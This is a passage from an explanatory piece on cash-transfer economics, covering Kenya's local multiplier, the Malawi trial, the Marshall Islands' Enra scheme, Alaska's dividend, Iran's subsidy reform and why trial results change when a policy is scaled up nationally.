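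Egger and colleagues dealt with this by randomising twice. They sorted neighbouring villages into 68 groups and randomly chose 33 for heavy treatment. They then randomly chose which villages received grants, two-thirds of those in the heavily treated groups and one-third of those in the other 35. Chance therefore decided how much grant money went to the neighbours of a village that received none. If households in these villages spent more when they were in a heavily treated group, the extra spending can be attributed to their neighbours' grants.

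The groups were a blunt tool, because the average household had seven other villages within two kilometres, some of them in a different group. The researchers therefore also measured how much cash had arrived close to each household. In simplified form, their equation for the recipient households is

$$y = \alpha + \beta A_{\text{own}} + \gamma A_{\text{near}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is an outcome such as yearly spending, $A_{\text{own}}$ is the cash paid out in the household's own village, $A_{\text{near}}$ is the cash paid out in other villages within two kilometres, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. An ordinary village trial rests on the assumption that $\gamma$ is zero. A similar equation for households that received no grant relates their spending to all the cash nearby. Poorer villages got more money because more of their households qualified, so the team used only the differences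 in cash that the lottery had created.

The grants raised business revenue by 65 per cent in treated villages and by 48 per cent in control villages, compared with what it would have been without any grants in the area. An evaluator who only compared the two groups would have concluded that the grants did nothing for local trade, because businesses in treated villages took in no more than those in control villages.

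About a year and a half after the payments began, households that received no grant were spending 13 per cent more than they otherwise would have, almost the same increase as the recipients. They hadn't borrowed or run down their savings, and gifts from recipients covered less than 3 per cent of the increase. Their extra income came mostly from wages paid by businesses that had more customers. The two increases were similar partly because recipients had probably spent much of their grants before the survey. Among the households that received no grant, most of the gains went to better-off ones that had not qualified, and inequality in the villages did not fall significantly.

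### The multiplier, step by step

A local multiplier is the extra output an area produces for each dollar that arrives from outside. Suppose a village receives $1,000 and its people spend three-quarters of any extra income on things local people make or sell. They save the rest or spend it on goods from elsewhere.

The recipients spend $750 locally, on maize flour, a carpenter's work or a haircut. That $750 is now income for the miller, the carpenter and the barber. They spend three-quarters of it locally as well, which is about $560, and the people who receive that spend about $420. Each round is smaller than the one before. With $m$ standing for the share spent locally, the rounds add up to

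$$M = m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{m}{1-m}.$$

If $m$ is 0.75, the multiplier $M$ is 3, so the $1,000 leads to $3,000 of extra local output. This total excludes the $1,000 itself, because a gift is not production.

Egger and colleagues estimated $m$ at 0.76 for their villages. Recipients spent about 93 per cent of the grant within 27 months, counting durable goods and housing, and a little under a fifth of that spending paid for goods brought in from elsewhere. With $m$ at 0.76, the formula gives 3.2. This is only a rough check, since it assumes that everyone in the chain spends like a recipient and that all rounds of spending are finished.

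The main estimate covers what actually happened over 29 months. Extra spending by households and businesses came to $2.58 for each dollar of grants. Extra profits, wages and other income, calculated separately from different survey questions, came to $2.47. The two figures should match, because every purchase is someone's income, and it is reassuring that they nearly do.

The average of about 2.5 is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.39 and a rough 95 per cent range from about zero to five. By combining the two measures, the researchers could confidently reject a multiplier below zero, but the evidence that it exceeds one is weaker. They also had few interviews from the first months after the grants, when people probably spent the most. Leaving out the first nine months lowers the estimates to 2.07 for spending and 1.44 for income, while filling the gap with data from an earlier GiveDirectly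 study nearby raises the spending estimate to 3.14. People often quote the 2.5 in public without these caveats. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026), for example, repeats it with no margin of error.

### Why prices hardly moved

Researchers collected more than 320,000 prices for 70 products in monthly surveys of 61 markets, and found that the new money raised prices by 0.1 per cent on average. In the month when the most cash reached a market, the estimated rise was 0.4 per cent, and the researchers can rule out anything much above 1 per cent. Prices rose slightly more in remote markets, where fewer goods come in from outside. The method could have missed an increase that affected the whole study area equally, but a large one is unlikely because most effects were very local.

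Businesses produced much more even though people did not work noticeably more hours and businesses did not buy much new equipment. Egger and colleagues think they had capacity to spare. The average non-farm business had 1.9 customers an hour, and about seven in ten businesses had just one worker. A miller has to own a whole mill and be there all day even if only three people bring grain. If six come, he grinds twice as much with the same mill and the same day's work, and he has little reason to raise his price. Mills and welding shops, which work this way, earned about 60 per cent of manufacturing revenue in the area.

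Egger and colleagues called this explanation plausible but speculative, since they had not measured idle capacity directly. Some of them later did so in *Slack and Economic Development* (Walker, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed firms in rural and urban Kenya and found that larger firms, and firms in busier places with better access to markets, use more of their capacity. In their model the multiplier is meaningfully smaller in cities. The evidence on prices is less reassuring for land, because nobody can produce more of it. In the basic income experiment, owners in villages that received money valued their land 15 to 20 per cent higher than owners in the control villages, although few plots changed hands.

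### Would it work in a rich country?

The money in Siaya came from foreign donors, not local taxes. A government that taxes its own people to fund a basic income takes spending out of the economy as well as putting it in. Suppose it taxes $1,000 from people who would have spent half of it locally and gives it to people who spend three-quarters locally. First-round spending rises by $250 instead of $750, and if later rounds follow the same pattern as before, the multiplier falls from 3 to 1. Higher taxes might also lead people to work less, which would reduce the multiplier further. A country that could tax the profits foreign companies make from AI would be closer to the Kenyan case, because much of the money would come from abroad.

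The grants were also less than 0.1 per cent of Kenya's national output, so the central bank had no reason to respond. If a national scheme started to push up prices, a central bank would probably raise interest rates, which would cancel part of the boost. Egger and colleagues warn that a nationwide programme might not produce similar results, and that printing money to fund it would probably cause more inflation.

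The recipients' poverty also mattered. Most of them spent nearly all of the grant within about two years, while the employed Germans in the Berlin trial saved a good part of their money. A universal payment goes to many people who are even better off, so more of it would end up in savings or shares.

Small rich countries have a further problem. They import much of what they buy, so some of their payments would support production in other countries. The Kenyan villages were largely closed economies, where about four-fifths of spending went to local producers and sellers. If people in a small state spent 90 cents of each extra dollar but half of that went on imports, $m$ would be 0.45 and the multiplier only 0.8, before taxes. A large economy such as the United States is more like a Kenyan village in this respect than Denmark is, because Americans buy more of what they consume from each other.

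Spare capacity is the hardest condition to judge. In normal times a busy city has little of it, and landlords can't quickly supply more flats. But severe AI displacement could create spare capacity in a rich country. If many households lost their wages and stopped eating out, restaurants would be half empty, and a payment that brought customers back might raise output without raising prices much. Economists have found such idle capacity in rich countries during recessions. The case for a Kenyan-style boost is therefore stronger under mass displacement than in today's economy, where total employment has barely changed. Even then, the extra spending would be far from certain to create jobs, because companies might meet the new demand with more AI.

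So the figure of 2.5 is a poor guide to what a basic income would do in Finland or Germany, but the method is much easier to transfer. A government could vary the share of residents paid from one town to another and measure the effect on everyone else, including tenants and employers. Kela's researchers had wanted a second sample concentrated in certain municipalities for much the same reason.

### The larger test in Malawi

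GiveDirectly and some of the same economists are now testing whether the multiplier holds up when the payments are much larger. In Chiradzulu, a district of Malawi, the plan was to pay about $550 each to 110,000 adults, around half of the district's population. GiveWell, which is helping to pay for the research, explained its reasons in *University of Oxford — Support for GiveDirectly General Equilibrium RCT in Malawi* (2025). The sum is 125 per cent of an average household's yearly income, and nearly every adult qualifies, so the total is roughly ten times as large, relative to the local economy, as in Siaya. An inflow of that size may exhaust the spare capacity that could absorb a smaller one. The researchers are also telling some traders in advance that the money is coming and giving grants to some businesses, to see whether better-prepared sellers can prevent shortages.

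By September 2026 GiveDirectly's programme in Malawi had grown to $198 million for about 230,000 adults, according to Ncube's *The World’s Largest No-Strings Cash Experiment Is Paying Out in Malawi* (2026). GiveDirectly reports in *Taking the next big step in Malawi* that an earlier pilot in part of a district doubled the number of people above the poverty line within a year, with minimal inflation. The randomised trial will be a much better test of these effects than the charity's own account.

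Several teams of economists are registering their models of the Malawian economy in advance, under a scheme that Egger et al. set up in May (*The Macroeconomic Effects of Cash Transfers*, 2026). This should make it harder to fit an explanation to any result afterwards. The economists Kim and VanVuren find it surprising that the cash in earlier trials raised local income by more than the amount paid out, with little sign of higher prices. Idle capacity and trade with other places may both be part of the reason. The role of trade matters for a national scheme because a village can keep prices down by buying from the next town, but if every town has more money to spend, the extra goods have to come from idle businesses or from abroad.

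## Payments to whole populations in the Marshall Islands, Alaska and Iran

The Malawian programme covers whole districts, but donors fund it and each adult's payments end. Three governments have made ongoing payments to nearly everyone they govern, though none intended them as an experiment: Alaska since 1982, Iran since 2010 and the Marshall Islands since November 2025.

Paying everyone can show effects on rents, wages and prices that a small trial misses, and how people behave when they can expect the money to last. The government also has to fund the payments every year and decide who counts as a resident.

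A drawback of paying a whole population is that there is no unpaid group to compare the recipients with. If employment in Alaska falls after a dividend, the cause may be the dividend or the oil price, and researchers have no unpaid Alaskans to compare against to tell which.

### A stand-in for the missing control group

Economists often deal with this through the synthetic control method, which uses a weighted mix of other places as the missing comparison. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. No single Spanish region was similar enough, so they combined about 85 per cent Catalonia with 15 per cent Madrid to match the Basque economy before the violence. Income per person in the Basque Country later fell about 10 per cent below that of the mix.

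To illustrate this with an invented example, suppose an island starts paying cash to all its residents in year 4 and two neighbours never do. The table gives the percentage of adults in work.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island that pays everyone | 61 | 63 | 61 | 60 |
| Neighbour A | 64 | 66 | 62 | 60 |
| Neighbour B | 52 | 54 | 58 | 56 |
| Three-quarters A, one-quarter B | 61 | 63 | 61 | 59 |

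Employment on the island fell by a point when the payments began, which looks like harm. But the mix, which had matched the island exactly for three years, fell by two points. The estimated effect of the payment is therefore a rise of one point. In general, the estimate for year $t$ is

$$\hat{\tau}_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt},$$

where $Y_{1t}$ is the outcome in the place that pays, $Y_{jt}$ is the outcome in comparison place $j$, and the weights $w_j$ are zero or more and add up to one. The researcher chooses the weights that best fit the years before the payment.

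Researchers test whether a one-point gap is meaningful by repeating the calculation for each place that made no payments, as if it had made them. If a third of those places show gaps just as large, the island's gap is probably due to chance. The method also depends on nothing else unusual happening to the island at about the same time, which no calculation can guarantee.

### Enra in the Marshall Islands

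The Marshall Islands, with about 42,000 people on atolls across the central Pacific, has a universal basic income scheme called Enra. Johnson (2025), in *Marshall Islands abuzz over universal basic income program*, reports that the first payment, in late November 2025, was $201.92 for every enrolled citizen living in the country, including children. By the end of September, 33,119 people had enrolled. About 60 per cent of the first round of payments went into bank accounts and the rest went out as paper cheques.

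The money for Enra comes from the United States. Under the Compact of Free Association, Washington gives the islands money and services, and U.S. forces get access to them. The two governments renewed the treaty in October 2023. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-87*, the new agreements restructured an existing trust fund so that it could pay for public services or for distributions to eligible recipients. Article 17 of the trust fund agreement is the legal basis for Enra, under the name Individual Support Distribution. The Marshallese parliament, the Nitijela, then has to put the money in its budget, and its *Appropriations (Financial Year 2026) Act 2025* sets aside $27.6 million.

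The International Monetary Fund's regular review of the economy, *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), describes the rules. Every eligible person must receive the same amount, and both governments must agree on who is eligible. Each year the Marshallese government submits a plan to a joint committee on which the American members have an effective veto. The government can withdraw at most 4 per cent of the average value of one of the fund's accounts over three years. The fund held $568 million at the end of fiscal 2022 and $684 million a year later, and the account held about $832 million at the end of fiscal 2024. Four per cent of the average, about $695 million, is $27.8 million, very close to the sum in the budget.

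The scheme is large for the economy. The IMF puts the cost in fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, at $27 million, and projects a GDP of $332.2 million for that year:

$$\frac{27}{332.2} \approx 8.1\%.$$

The Marshall Islands' payment of $800 a year is only about 6 per cent of the average formal-sector wage, but it is a large expense for the treasury because output per person is low and many people have no formal job.

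Because the rules fix the total, each new recipient reduces everyone else's share. By the second payment, in March 2026, enrolment had jumped to 40,610, and each person's payment fell to about $160. Johnson (2026) reports that President Hilda Heine then pressed for more money to help people with soaring fuel and food prices. The World Bank added $1.6 million to each of the last two payments of the fiscal year, which brought the May payment back to $200 per person. Including this $3.2 million, the year's cost is about 9 per cent of GDP.

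For fiscal 2027 the government did not need the World Bank. The Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Trust Fund Committee Approves Fiscal Year 2027 Individual Support Distribution* (2026) reports an approved distribution of $32.5 million, of which $32 million goes to citizens. That is again about 9 per cent of GDP as projected by the IMF. Split among 41,000 people, the $32 million comes to about $195 per person each quarter.

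Whether the fund can sustain the payments depends mostly on inflation. It has earned an average of 7.5 per cent a year since it began. At that rate, if the government withdraws 4 per cent a year, the balance grows by about 3.5 per cent in dollars but loses purchasing power whenever inflation is higher than that. The IMF expected inflation of 5.9 per cent in fiscal 2026 and 2.4 per cent by the end of the decade.

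### What Enra has done so far

The government hopes Enra will slow emigration. The population fell by a fifth between 2011 and 2021, from 53,158 to 42,418, and Marshallese citizens can live in the United States without a visa. *Marshall Islands launches first universal basic income scheme to stop outward migration* (Evans, 2026) reports that Finance Minister David Paul described the payment as an incentive to stay and "an investment in our people".

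A rough calculation suggests the incentive to stay is weak for single workers and stronger for families. The Marshallese minimum wage was $4 an hour in fiscal 2025, or about $8,300 for a full-time year, compared with about $15,100 at the American federal minimum of $7.25. An extra $800 closes roughly an eighth of that gap. A couple with three children gets $4,000, which closes more than half of the gap if only one parent works. Prices differ between the two countries, and many American states set minimum wages well above the federal one, so the pull of emigration is probably stronger than in this calculation.

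Nobody has yet published an estimate of Enra's effect on migration, work or prices. Nematova and Ryu call the effect on migration an open question in *Beyond Cash*, written for the United Nations Development Programme in November 2026. They note that 40,714 people received $215.85 each in August, and that such figures describe delivery but not what the money did for anyone. The early reports are anecdotes, such as Johnson's description of crowds in every shop and restaurant after each payment, and of a hospital in Majuro with no patients on the day the first cheques came out.

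Many people tried to register just before the first payment and had to wait until January, so the rise in enrolment is not evidence that emigrants came home. The Social Security Administration, which runs the scheme, has since begun checking its list against immigration records. It removes people who have been abroad for more than 90 days, except students, diplomats, and medical patients and their escorts. The first check removed about 410 names.

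The IMF's assessment is a forecast, made before the first payment. Its staff expected much of the extra spending to go on imports, which would limit both inflation and any boost to local output. They thought rents, restaurant meals and transport could still become more expensive. They also warned that people might hold out for higher wages and that the scheme would be hard to cut once it had started. They advised the government to replace it "at the earliest feasible opportunity" with one aimed at people in need.

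The government replied that targeting would not make the scheme much smaller. That is plausible because, according to Paul, 46 per cent of people told the last census they worried about their next meal. Senator Kitlang Kabua wanted to limit the money to people in need and attach conditions such as school attendance. Paul thought enforcing such conditions would cost more than it was worth, and that paying everyone left less room for corruption. The government also saw little risk that the payment would discourage work, since it was modest and the islands had more workers than jobs.

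The IMF has a stronger case when it points to other uses for the money. The rules allow the same withdrawals to pay for schools, clinics or sea defences, and Enra's budget is more than half the $52 million that the Compact grants each year for public services. The government replied that it had limited capacity to carry out such investments. The scheme has grown in the year since the IMF gave its advice.

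Enra would be hard to evaluate even with good data. Micronesia and Palau are the obvious comparison countries, but both also have amended compacts with the United States. Meanwhile, the Marshall Islands was cutting income tax, raising the minimum wage in stages towards $5.25 and spending another $20 million a year on its remote outer islands. A synthetic control would capture the combined effect of Enra and these policies. The economic statistics are also poor, with errors and omissions in the country's external accounts reaching 22 per cent of GDP in fiscal 2023.

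The travel records are more promising because they could show whether departures slowed after November 2025, and whether large families, who gain the most, became less likely to leave than single adults. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sees the scheme as a test case for the Pacific but not as a blueprint, because other island states have different budgets and institutions.

### Alaska's dividend

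Alaska has paid its residents for more than forty years, so researchers have far more data to study. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into a Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year. The dividend has ranged from about $330 in 1984 to nearly $3,300 in 2022, and was $1,000 in 2025.

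In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) estimated the dividend's effect on employment by comparing Alaska with a synthetic control built from other American states. They used the same monthly household survey that Meng and Chen used for AI. They found no effect on the share of people in work. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 per cent, which implies a starting level of about 10.6 per cent. Since total employment did not change, full-time work must have fallen by about as much as part-time work rose.

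This was surprising because payments to selected people usually reduce work a little, as the trial in Illinois and Texas later did. Jones and Marinescu explain that Alaskans spend their dividends locally, so shops and restaurants hire more people, which makes up for those who choose to work less. As suggestive evidence, they report that employment fell in industries that sell mainly outside the state, which gain nothing from local spending, but not in industries that serve local customers. If they are right, Alaska is the best evidence from a rich economy that a general equilibrium effect can offset a loss of work.

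The estimate has a serious weakness. The survey identifies Alaska separately only from 1977, so the researchers had just five years before the first dividend in which to match the state to its stand-in, and those years were unusual. Construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline had just ended, oil revenue was about to surge, and in 1980 the state abolished its personal income tax. Ending the tax gave people more reason to work by raising take-home pay, and public spending from oil revenue created jobs. Both could have hidden a fall in employment caused by the dividend, and researchers cannot repeat the experiment to check.

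The dividend is also small, at about a thousand dollars a year. That is less than a tenth of what participants in the American trial received, and few people could consider leaving a job because of it. The Alaskan result is good evidence that a modest permanent payment has little effect on employment, but weak evidence about a payment large enough to live on.

Alaska's history also shows how much a permanent payment can depend on politics. For decades the state set the dividend by a formula based on the fund's earnings. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it to save money. Since then legislators have argued each year over how to divide the money between dividends and schools and other services, so Alaskans can count on a payment but can't be sure of the amount.

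### Iran's transfers

Iran made payments to a far larger population than the Marshall Islands or Alaska. It had about 75 million people in December 2010, when the government ended decades of selling fuel, electricity and bread far below cost. The price of diesel rose about ninefold and the price of rationed petrol fourfold. To compensate, the state paid households 455,000 rials (then about $45) a month for each member, usually into the account of the head of the household. More than nine in ten Iranians received the money.

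In *Cash transfers and labor supply* (2018), Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei put Iran's transfer at 29 per cent of median household income, a far bigger share than Alaska's dividend. Many Iranians believed that it had made the poor stop working. The two economists tested this with a national survey that interviewed some of the same households before and after the payments began. Everyone got the same sum, so it was a much larger share of a poor family's income than of a rich one's. If cash discouraged work, poor families should have reduced their work the most.

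They found no such pattern in hours or in the share of people working or looking for work. If anything, women and self-employed men worked more. An earlier, 2017 version of the research found one exception, among young people with weak ties to the labour market. It also suggested that some people in service trades had used the money to expand their businesses, which resembles the Kenyan finding that people moved into their own shops and stalls.

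Because the method compares households with one another, it would miss any change in prices or wages that affected everyone alike. The same families were also paying much more for fuel and bread, so their net gain was smaller than 29 per cent, which may have weakened the urge to work less. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a large payment to a whole population must cause large numbers of people to stop working, at least in the first year or so.

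The government kept the payment at 455,000 rials while consumer prices more than doubled between 2010 and 2013, according to World Bank figures. By 2019, inflation had cut the payment's purchasing power to less than a fifth of its original level.

The way Iran's government financed the programme contributed to inflation. The law allocated half of the money from higher energy prices to households and the rest to businesses and the state, but households received nearly all of it. The revenue fell short, and the government borrowed from the central bank to cover the gap. International sanctions were probably a larger cause of inflation, since the rial lost more than half its value in 2012 and imports became much more expensive, but economists cannot cleanly separate the two effects.

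Inflation reduced the real value of the payments without Iran's government having to announce a cut. In 2014 the government tried to cut the programme openly by asking Iranians who did not need the money to give it up, but more than 70 million people signed up to keep it. This fits the IMF's warning that such a scheme is hard to reverse. Enra has a different safeguard, because its payments rise and fall with the value of a fund held in dollars, and the Marshall Islands has no currency of its own to print.

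### Where the money came from

All three governments avoided the hardest part of a national basic income, raising the money from people's earnings. The Marshall Islands funds Enra with American taxpayers' money and investment returns, Alaska funds its dividend with oil money and investment returns, and Iran used money it had been spending on energy subsidies. Alaska abolished its income tax two years before its first dividend, and the Marshall Islands cut its income tax shortly before Enra began, so workers in both places were keeping more of their pay when the payments started.

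A country without such a source would have to raise taxes. If it spent 8 per cent of GDP, as the Marshall Islands does, and wages made up half of GDP, a tax on wages would have to rise by about 16 percentage points even if nobody worked less in response. None of these schemes shows how people react when the payment arrives together with a tax increase of that size. Iran comes closest, since households paid through higher fuel prices, but that worked like a tax on energy and left the tax on an extra hour's pay unchanged.

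None of the three programs drew on AI profits. Like oil rents, AI rents may go to a few owners and exceed what was needed to attract their investment. But Alaska's oil lies under state-owned land and cannot be moved, whereas an AI company can book its profits in another country.

Taiwan, with about 23 million people, has come nearest to paying everyone out of the AI boom. Santens reports that its president has proposed including NT$10,000 (about $314) per person in the 2027 budget, at a total cost of about $7.4 billion. The government presents the payment as an AI dividend, funded by higher projected revenue that comes mostly from the chipmaker TSMC. It would be Taiwan's third universal payment in five years, but each has been a single sum, so it is not a basic income. The payment also would not show how AI companies respond to a new tax, because it would be funded by a windfall from a company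 that already dominates its market, without any new tax on AI.

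## Why results change when a trial becomes national policy

Suppose a Finnish finance minister wants to know what would happen if every adult in the country received €560 a month for good. The best starting point is the trial, in which recipients worked about a day and a half more than the control group in the first year. But the trial paid 2,000 unemployed people for two years, through an agency that already handled their benefits, while everyone else's pay, rent and taxes stayed as they were. The minister has to adjust for each of these differences:

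$$E_{\text{scale}} = E_{\text{trial}} + c_{\text{who}} + c_{\text{duration}} + c_{\text{delivery}} + c_{\text{prices}} + c_{\text{taxes}}.$$

Here $E_{\text{trial}}$ is the effect the trial measured, and each $c$ corrects for one way the national policy differs from the trial. A correction can be positive or negative. The corrections also interact, since a tax rise matters more to someone who expects to pay it for life, so the minister should work out each one with the earlier ones already applied.

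Most trials measure only the first term, and economists take the others from elsewhere. In *Learning What to Learn*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2025) found that about a third of the experimental papers in the American Economic Association's journals over the past decade combined an experiment with other data. In their example, a government pilots school payments in a few Kenyan districts and takes its estimate of the effect on wages from a programme in Mexico. If that estimate is badly wrong, a larger trial won't correct the result.

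### The people and places tested

Only 31 per cent of experiments in leading economics journals draw their participants from a larger population, according to a count that Epanomeritakis and Viviano cite. Kela did this in Finland's trial, choosing recipients at random from everyone in the target group, so the result should hold for Finns aged 25 to 58 on the flat-rate benefit. It provides no evidence about the 2.6 million Finns with jobs, who would make up more than half the recipients of a national scheme.

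Trial sites can also be unrepresentative, and repeating a trial at several sites does not necessarily solve the problem. Opower, an American company, works with electricity utilities to send households letters comparing their consumption with their neighbours'. By February 2013, the utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) used these trials to check how well the early results predicted the later ones. The letters cut electricity use by 1.7 per cent in the first ten sites, but by an average of 1.26 per cent in the next 101.

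Allcott had detailed data on the 508,000 households in the first ten sites, but correcting for the differences between early and later customers made his prediction worse. Later sites had more homes with electric heating, which save more when they get the letters, so the corrected forecast rose to about 1.9 per cent. A second method did better but was still 0.41 percentage points too high. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

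The letter was nearly the same everywhere, so the difference in results came from the customers and the utilities. Utilities in richer, more environmentally minded areas signed up first, and their customers responded more. Many utilities began with heavy users, who had more to cut, and added other households later. For-profit utilities mostly waited for the early results, and then got smaller savings. Allcott still found that randomised trials from other sites predicted a site's results better than a non-randomised study of the site itself.

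China has run policy trials on a much larger scale. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) covers 633 experiments that central ministries began between 1980 and 2020, usually in selected cities or counties. In 80.7 per cent of them, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out, although the national planning commission wanted sites to be fairly representative. In about half, the gap was too large to put down to chance. For example, the ministries tried out carbon trading in five cities and two provinces, all among the most developed in the country.

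Ambition and patronage explain nearly half of this pattern. Local leaders with better promotion prospects took part in more experiments. When a new minister had once worked in a province, the ministry assigned 28.8 per cent more experiments there. Policies tested in richer places were more likely to become national, and after the roll-out the places most like the test sites benefited most.

Bias in the choice of trial sites is common but avoidable. Wang and Yang cite research that found little of it among the American states that lead in adopting new policies, or in two research networks' trials of conditional cash payments and small loans. The bias seems to depend on who picks the sites and what they stand to gain.

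A small state that volunteers to test a basic income resembles an early Opower utility, since it probably has unusually good records and unusually interested politicians. There have been too few national trials to estimate the resulting error, and even its direction is unclear. Finland's efficient administration may make a payment work better there than it would elsewhere, but its existing benefits leave less hardship for the payment to relieve than there would be in the United States.

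### How long the payments last

People who know that a payment will stop tend to save part of it. Someone with 40 years left to live who gets $1,000 a year for four years can spend only about $100 more each year for the rest of their life, which gives them little reason to work less. The same annual payment for life is worth ten times as much.

In *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*, Daruich and Fernández (2024) use a computer model of the American economy to compare how people respond to temporary and permanent payments. The simulated people choose whether to go to college, how much to work and save, and how much to spend on their children's upbringing. When their non-work income rises by 10 per cent, they cut their hours by 0.14 per cent if the extra money lasts four years and 0.63 per cent if it lasts for life. In this model, a four-year trial would therefore show less than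 a quarter of the reduction in work that a permanent payment would cause.

These responses are simulated, but the model does well on a related test, predicting how much less people earn after winning a lottery. Lottery prizes are among the closest things in rich countries to a lasting increase in income. American winners earned about $2.34 a year less for every $100 they won, and the simulated winners earned $2.20 less. In Sweden the drop was smaller, at $1.31 a year, but it stayed about the same over the ten years researchers followed the winners, adding up to about $13 per $100. In Illinois and Texas, recipients' earnings fell by a similar share, about an eighth of their payments, but the Swedish winners' losses had not yet begun to fade.

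A short trial can also exaggerate the benefits. The Finnish bonus for taking a job ran only until December 2018, so anyone considering going back to work had a reason to do it before then. A permanent bonus would remove that deadline, but it would also give people time to train for a better job. The twelve-year promise in Kenya did not reduce total work, but no rich country has run a trial that promises people enough to live on for that long.

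### Who delivers the policy

Governments often take over programmes that charities have tested. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, studied what is lost when this happens. Kenyan schools were short of teachers, and earlier trials had found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts improved pupils' learning. The researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three equal groups. Each school in the first group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, each school in the second got one through the government on the same contract terms, and schools in the third got none.

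Test scores in the charity's schools rose by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The effect in the government's schools was indistinguishable from zero. According to *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, contract teachers were in class 73 per cent of the time in the charity's schools and 63 per cent in the government's. The government also paid its teachers an average of three months late, compared with two months for the charity, and inspected fewer schools.

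Politics mattered as well. In October 2010, four months into the pilot, the education ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country without waiting for the results. The national teachers' union, which would not have reacted to a charity hiring 64 teachers, demanded permanent jobs and union wages for all of them. The contracts were supposed to work by making teachers believe that their jobs depended on performance, but teachers whom the government had hired for the pilot were less likely to believe this.

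Bold and colleagues also varied the teachers' pay, how they were hired, and the training of the parents' committees that oversaw them. Some combinations raised scores even under government management, though the researchers had few schools in each. The ministry adopted none of these combinations for the national programme. Bold and colleagues point out that other programmes have kept working after governments took them over, such as deworming schoolchildren, which governments have expanded on a large scale.

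The same problem arose inside government in China. Wang and Yang found that counties spent about 5 per cent more than usual in the policy area under trial, especially if their leaders had good prospects of promotion. The extra spending did not recur when the policy went national. Local leaders had good reason to make trials succeed, because taking part in a successful trial was associated with a 22.3 per cent higher chance of promotion. The central government did not fully allow for this. A policy was also more likely to become national if a county happened to receive a windfall from selling land during the trial, which had nothing to do with the policy's merits.

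Who delivers a policy probably matters less when the policy is cash. A bank transfer of €560 is worth the same whoever sends it, while a teacher's effect depends on attendance and effort. In Finland, the same agency paid both the trial and the ordinary benefits, so no handover could have affected the result. The correction would be larger for policies that combine money with services, such as the mentoring and retraining in the American AI Dividend, and for safety inspections of AI companies, which depend on the inspectors' skill.

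Even when a government delivers a policy well, its results can look worse than researchers' because journals favour trials with striking results, which makes the published average too high. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, studied nudges, which are small changes in how officials present a choice, such as a reworded letter or a reminder. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people taking the intended action by 8.7 percentage points on average. In 126 trials by two American government units, covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 per cent of the gap, and differences in the kinds of nudge explain most of the rest.

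In the formula, that error is part of $E_{\text{trial}}$. The large basic income trials are somewhat protected against it because the researchers registered their plans in advance, and the Finnish researchers published their near-zero first-year result. The risk is greater with the many small American pilots, because readers may hear only about the successes.

### Prices and wages

Changes in prices and wages can make a national policy work better or worse than its trial suggested. The Kenyan grants were more valuable than a trial of scattered households would have shown, because recipients' spending also raised other people's incomes nearby. In Helsinki, higher rents would probably absorb part of a national payment. If people left unpleasant jobs, employers would have to raise wages to fill them, which would help workers who stayed but raise prices for everyone else.

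Economists disagree even about whether a basic income would make people work more or less. Weston (2026), in *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium*, analysed a model in which the state takes part of everyone's wages and shares it out equally. A bigger basic income leads people to work more if they expect their own extra effort to make others work much harder, which enlarges the shared pot, but to work less if they expect only a weak reaction. The second assumption seems much more plausible in a country of millions, where hardly anyone would notice one person's extra hours. Weston's results are mathematical and don't show which assumption is true, and a trial with 2,000 recipients couldn't show it either.

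### The tax that pays for it

The tax correction is probably the largest for a country without oil money or foreign aid, and the Finnish case makes it possible to estimate it roughly. Finland has about 4.6 million adults. Paying each of them €560 a month costs

$$4.6 \text{ million} \times €560 \times 12 \approx €31 \text{ billion}$$

a year, or about 11 per cent of GDP. The payment would replace some existing benefits, and the saving depends mainly on pensioners. There are roughly 1.6 million of them, and perhaps another 400,000 people of working age live on benefits. If the government cut every pension and benefit by €560, it would save about €13 billion. If it left pensions alone, perhaps because people regard them as something they have paid for, it would save less than €3 billion.

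Total wages in Finland come to about €115 billion a year. The table shows what happens if a flat tax on all wages covers the remaining cost and nobody works less because of it.

| | Payment replaces part of pensions and benefits | Payment replaces working-age benefits only |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost per year | €17.5 billion | €28.2 billion |
| Rise in tax on wages | 15 points | 25 points |
| Participation tax rate at a wage of €2,000 | 58% | 67% |
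| Monthly gain from that job, compared with ordinary rules | €160 more | €30 less |

Even in the cheaper version, the tax takes back about two-thirds of the extra €460 a month that the trial offered for taking that job. In the other version, the tax takes back all of the extra money, and an unemployed person has slightly less to gain from a job than before the reform.

Both versions are optimistic because they assume that people keep working as much as before. If people worked 5 per cent less, and the state had been collecting 40 cents in tax on each euro of the lost wages, the cheaper version would need a tax rise of about 18 percentage points instead of 15.

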